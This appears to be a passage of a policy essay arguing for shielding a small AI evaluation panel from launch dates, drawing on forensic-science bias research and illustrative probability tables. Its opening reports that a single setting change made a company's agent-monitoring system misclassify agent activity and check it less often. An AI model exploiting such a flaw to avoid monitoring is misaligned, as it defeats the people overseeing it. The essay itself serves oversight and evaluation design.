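Many people who want stronger oversight of AI companies want evaluators to know more. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, which might include attending meetings, reading internal messaging channels and interviewing staff. During a pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's monitoring system misclassify the activity of AI agents, so that it was much less likely to check them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Although this was a test of monitoring rather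 than of a model's capabilities, testers trying to draw out a dangerous ability also need to know where to look.

Forensic scientists have the same argument. Undark's *When does context become bias?* (2025) describes the 2022 Sydney Declaration, in which 16 forensic scientists complained that their profession had become specialised laboratory work cut off from the crime scene. Scotland's head of forensics supports their view with a case from 2017. Laboratories had routinely swabbed only the outside of guns, but a ballistics specialist working with DNA and fingerprint experts took one apart and found blood inside. The blood led police to a man connected with an illegal firearms network.

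These examples show that context helps people find evidence, but not that it helps them judge the evidence afterwards. Context can make their judgment worse. In a study Thompson describes, experts interpreting ultrasound scans of the heart had a much higher rate of false positives when they knew the patient's symptoms and other test results.

Dror responds to the Sydney Declaration by proposing that scientists examine the crime scene with full knowledge of the case, while different people analyse the evidence in the laboratory. An AI company could divide the work the same way. Investigators would know as much as possible, including the launch date if they came across it, and a separate panel would judge what they found. New Zealand's government forensic laboratory already does something similar with bloodstains. *Contextual Information Management* (2018) describes its protocol, in which a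 second person checks the interpretation without the case information. The laboratory chose this design partly because it would barely disrupt existing work.

Charnock and colleagues worry that embedded evaluators will lose their independence if they stay at a company for a long time, and suggest that non-embedded colleagues periodically review their findings. Those reviewers could serve as the shielded panel if nobody told them the launch date.

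The main weakness of this division is that the panel can't judge evidence the investigators never found. Suppose investigators have an 80% chance of uncovering a dangerous ability, but only 60% when they know a launch is close. Suppose also that the panel recognises the danger in 90% of the cases it sees, but in only 75% when its members know about the launch.

| Who knows about the launch | Chance that a dangerous model gets a "crossed" verdict |
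|---|---|
| Investigators and panel | 45% |
| Investigators only | 54% |
| Nobody | 72% |

In this invented example, shielding the panel recovers only a third of what the company loses by letting everyone know. Fixed stopping rules would have to recover the rest. The panel should also see the investigators' abandoned leads and be able to send them back for more tests. It could refuse to give a verdict when the evidence is thin. Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result.

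It is also hard to decide what counts as irrelevant. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, found no consensus among analysts and concluded that each discipline should agree on what is relevant before trying to manage the contextual information analysts receive. AI evaluators would probably disagree about whether the previous model's verdict or staff opinions are relevant, but hardly about revenue forecasts. The premise holds for people who judge the evidence and for a short list of commercial facts, but extending it to investigators would be a mistake.

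### Who would warn that testing is too short?

Evaluators who know the launch date can tell whether they have enough time to test. Apollo Research, for example, declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally because it had too little time before the launch. If no evaluator knows the schedule, a company can cut testing short without anyone being able to say why.

Evaluators can object to a deadline without knowing the reason for it. As long as they know how many days they have, they can report that they need more. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company agreed to extra visits to resolve open questions, and the work took six days instead of two. Charnock and colleagues warn that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding. A deadline can have this effect whether or not evaluators know the launch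 date.

Someone independent should still know the schedule. If only the company's information manager knows it, the company controls whether anyone is warned that there is too little time for testing. An outside investigator who doesn't vote on the verdict could see the launch plan and complain to the board if it left too little time. Once the panel had filed its verdict and learned the date, it could say publicly if the testing had been rushed. Shielding that prevented evaluators from ever discussing the schedule would do more harm than good.

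A co-author of the Sydney Declaration objected, in a comment on the Undark article, that nobody had assessed what Dror's division of labour would cost. Nobody has assessed the cost of shielding in AI companies either, so any figure is a guess. Suppose it costs $50,000 per model in staff time. In the earlier example, drift among evaluators added 30 missed dangers per 1,000 models. If there is a one in ten chance that such drift exists, and shielding would remove it completely, shielding would prevent an average of three misses per 1,000 models, at about $17 million each. That is cheap if even a small share of those misses would lead to a catastrophe.

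False alarms may cost more than staff time, however. The same drift prevented 73 false alarms per 1,000 models, so shielding would bring back about seven on average, and one delayed launch could cost far more than $50,000. If the company finds that rate of false alarms too expensive, it should change the decision criterion openly instead of relying on nervous evaluators to shift it.

### What other remedies leave undone

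Financial independence addresses a larger and better documented problem than shielding does. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Hiding sale dates from the agencies would hardly have helped, because they knew who was paying and what the client wanted. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent administrator choose evaluators and pay them from a common fund, but those evaluators could still know that an unfavorable verdict would stop a launch planned for Friday.

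Publication rights protect the findings an evaluator makes, but they can't recover a worrying result that the evaluator has already explained away. State regulation mostly addresses who is qualified to evaluate. Under SB 813, which California enacted in September 2026, organisations can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but the law doesn't require developers to use designated organisations.

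Kalkar and colleagues argue that the designers of such systems should expect bias rather than assume that professional credentials or separation from the company will prevent it. This supports shielding in principle. However, they rely on the same forensic research as other advocates of shielding, so they add no independent evidence that shielding would work.

The strongest alternative to shielding is for the company to set and publish a decision criterion before testing. Shielding then adds protection only in cases the criterion doesn't cover, such as when the model does something nobody expected. Those cases may be common in tests for novel weapons or automated research, where companies struggle to say in advance what evidence would settle whether a model is dangerous. In a well-defined cyberattack test, shielding could add almost no protection.

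### Does the bias just move to the executives?

Executives know the launch date and make the final judgment, so they could overrule a shielded panel. Shielding is partly meant to move the influence of commercial stakes to executives, who have to weigh those stakes when they decide whether to release a model. It becomes a problem if they let the stakes change the verdict on what the model can do.

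Even then, it is better for the stakes to influence the outcome once than twice. In the earlier example, evaluators missed 16% of dangerous models when they required a score of 1. If knowing the stakes leads the evaluators to raise the required score by half a point, and the executives then raise it by another half point, the company misses 50%. If only the executives raise it, the company misses 31%. The executives may not realise that the evaluators have already raised the score because of the launch, just as a jury may not realise that a fingerprint examiner has already taken a confession into account.

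This reply fails if executives are determined to launch, because they will keep demanding more evidence. Shielding would then produce only a written verdict that contradicts theirs. That record could matter a great deal if the board, a regulator or the public sees it, but very little otherwise.

Bias can also move to an earlier stage, because executives who know the launch plans may choose the panel, set the criterion or rewrite the threshold. Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for novel weapons about a month before it judged Mythos 5 against the new version. A shielded panel would still have applied the new wording. Preventing bias at this earlier stage takes a public record of changes and a rule that a new threshold doesn't apply to models already in testing unless it is stricter.

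### The risk of a reassuring label

A panel that sees only five days of poor elicitation will reach a poorly supported verdict, however little it knows about the launch. Kalkar and colleagues make a related point about credentials, which can show that an evaluator is able to apply a method properly but not that the method can support the conclusion. A company that shields its panel will want to say so, and "blind evaluation" sounds rigorous, so the label could create a false sense of security. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely announcing that an outside review took place could do the same.

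The label could cancel out the benefit. In the earlier example, removing the drift lowered the chance that a cleared model was dangerous from 7.6% to 4.5%. Suppose the label persuades readers that a "not crossed" verdict is 20 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, when the true figure is 5.3. They would then put the chance of danger at about 1.2% instead of 4.5%. Even though the verdict is more reliable than before, they would trust it too much and might drop other precautions.

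Companies should report which facts they withheld, from whom and until when, along with the hours of testing and the limits of the evidence. Calling the evaluation "blind" would be misleading if the investigators and executives knew all of those facts.

### The version that survives

The argument supports shielding a small panel that judges borderline results after investigators with broad access have gathered the evidence. It doesn't justify keeping launch dates from everyone who tests a model. That would be hard to enforce, and it would leave investigators without context and outsiders without a warning when tests are rushed.

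Even this version of shielding depends on an effect that nobody has measured in AI evaluators, so companies should try it as an experiment. They could stop if several years of pooled results from half-shielded panels showed no useful difference. Shielding should not take money or time from longer testing, a published criterion or independent funding, all of which would be valuable even if launch dates did not affect anyone's judgment. A company that already applies its strictest safeguards whatever the verdict has little reason to shield evaluators.
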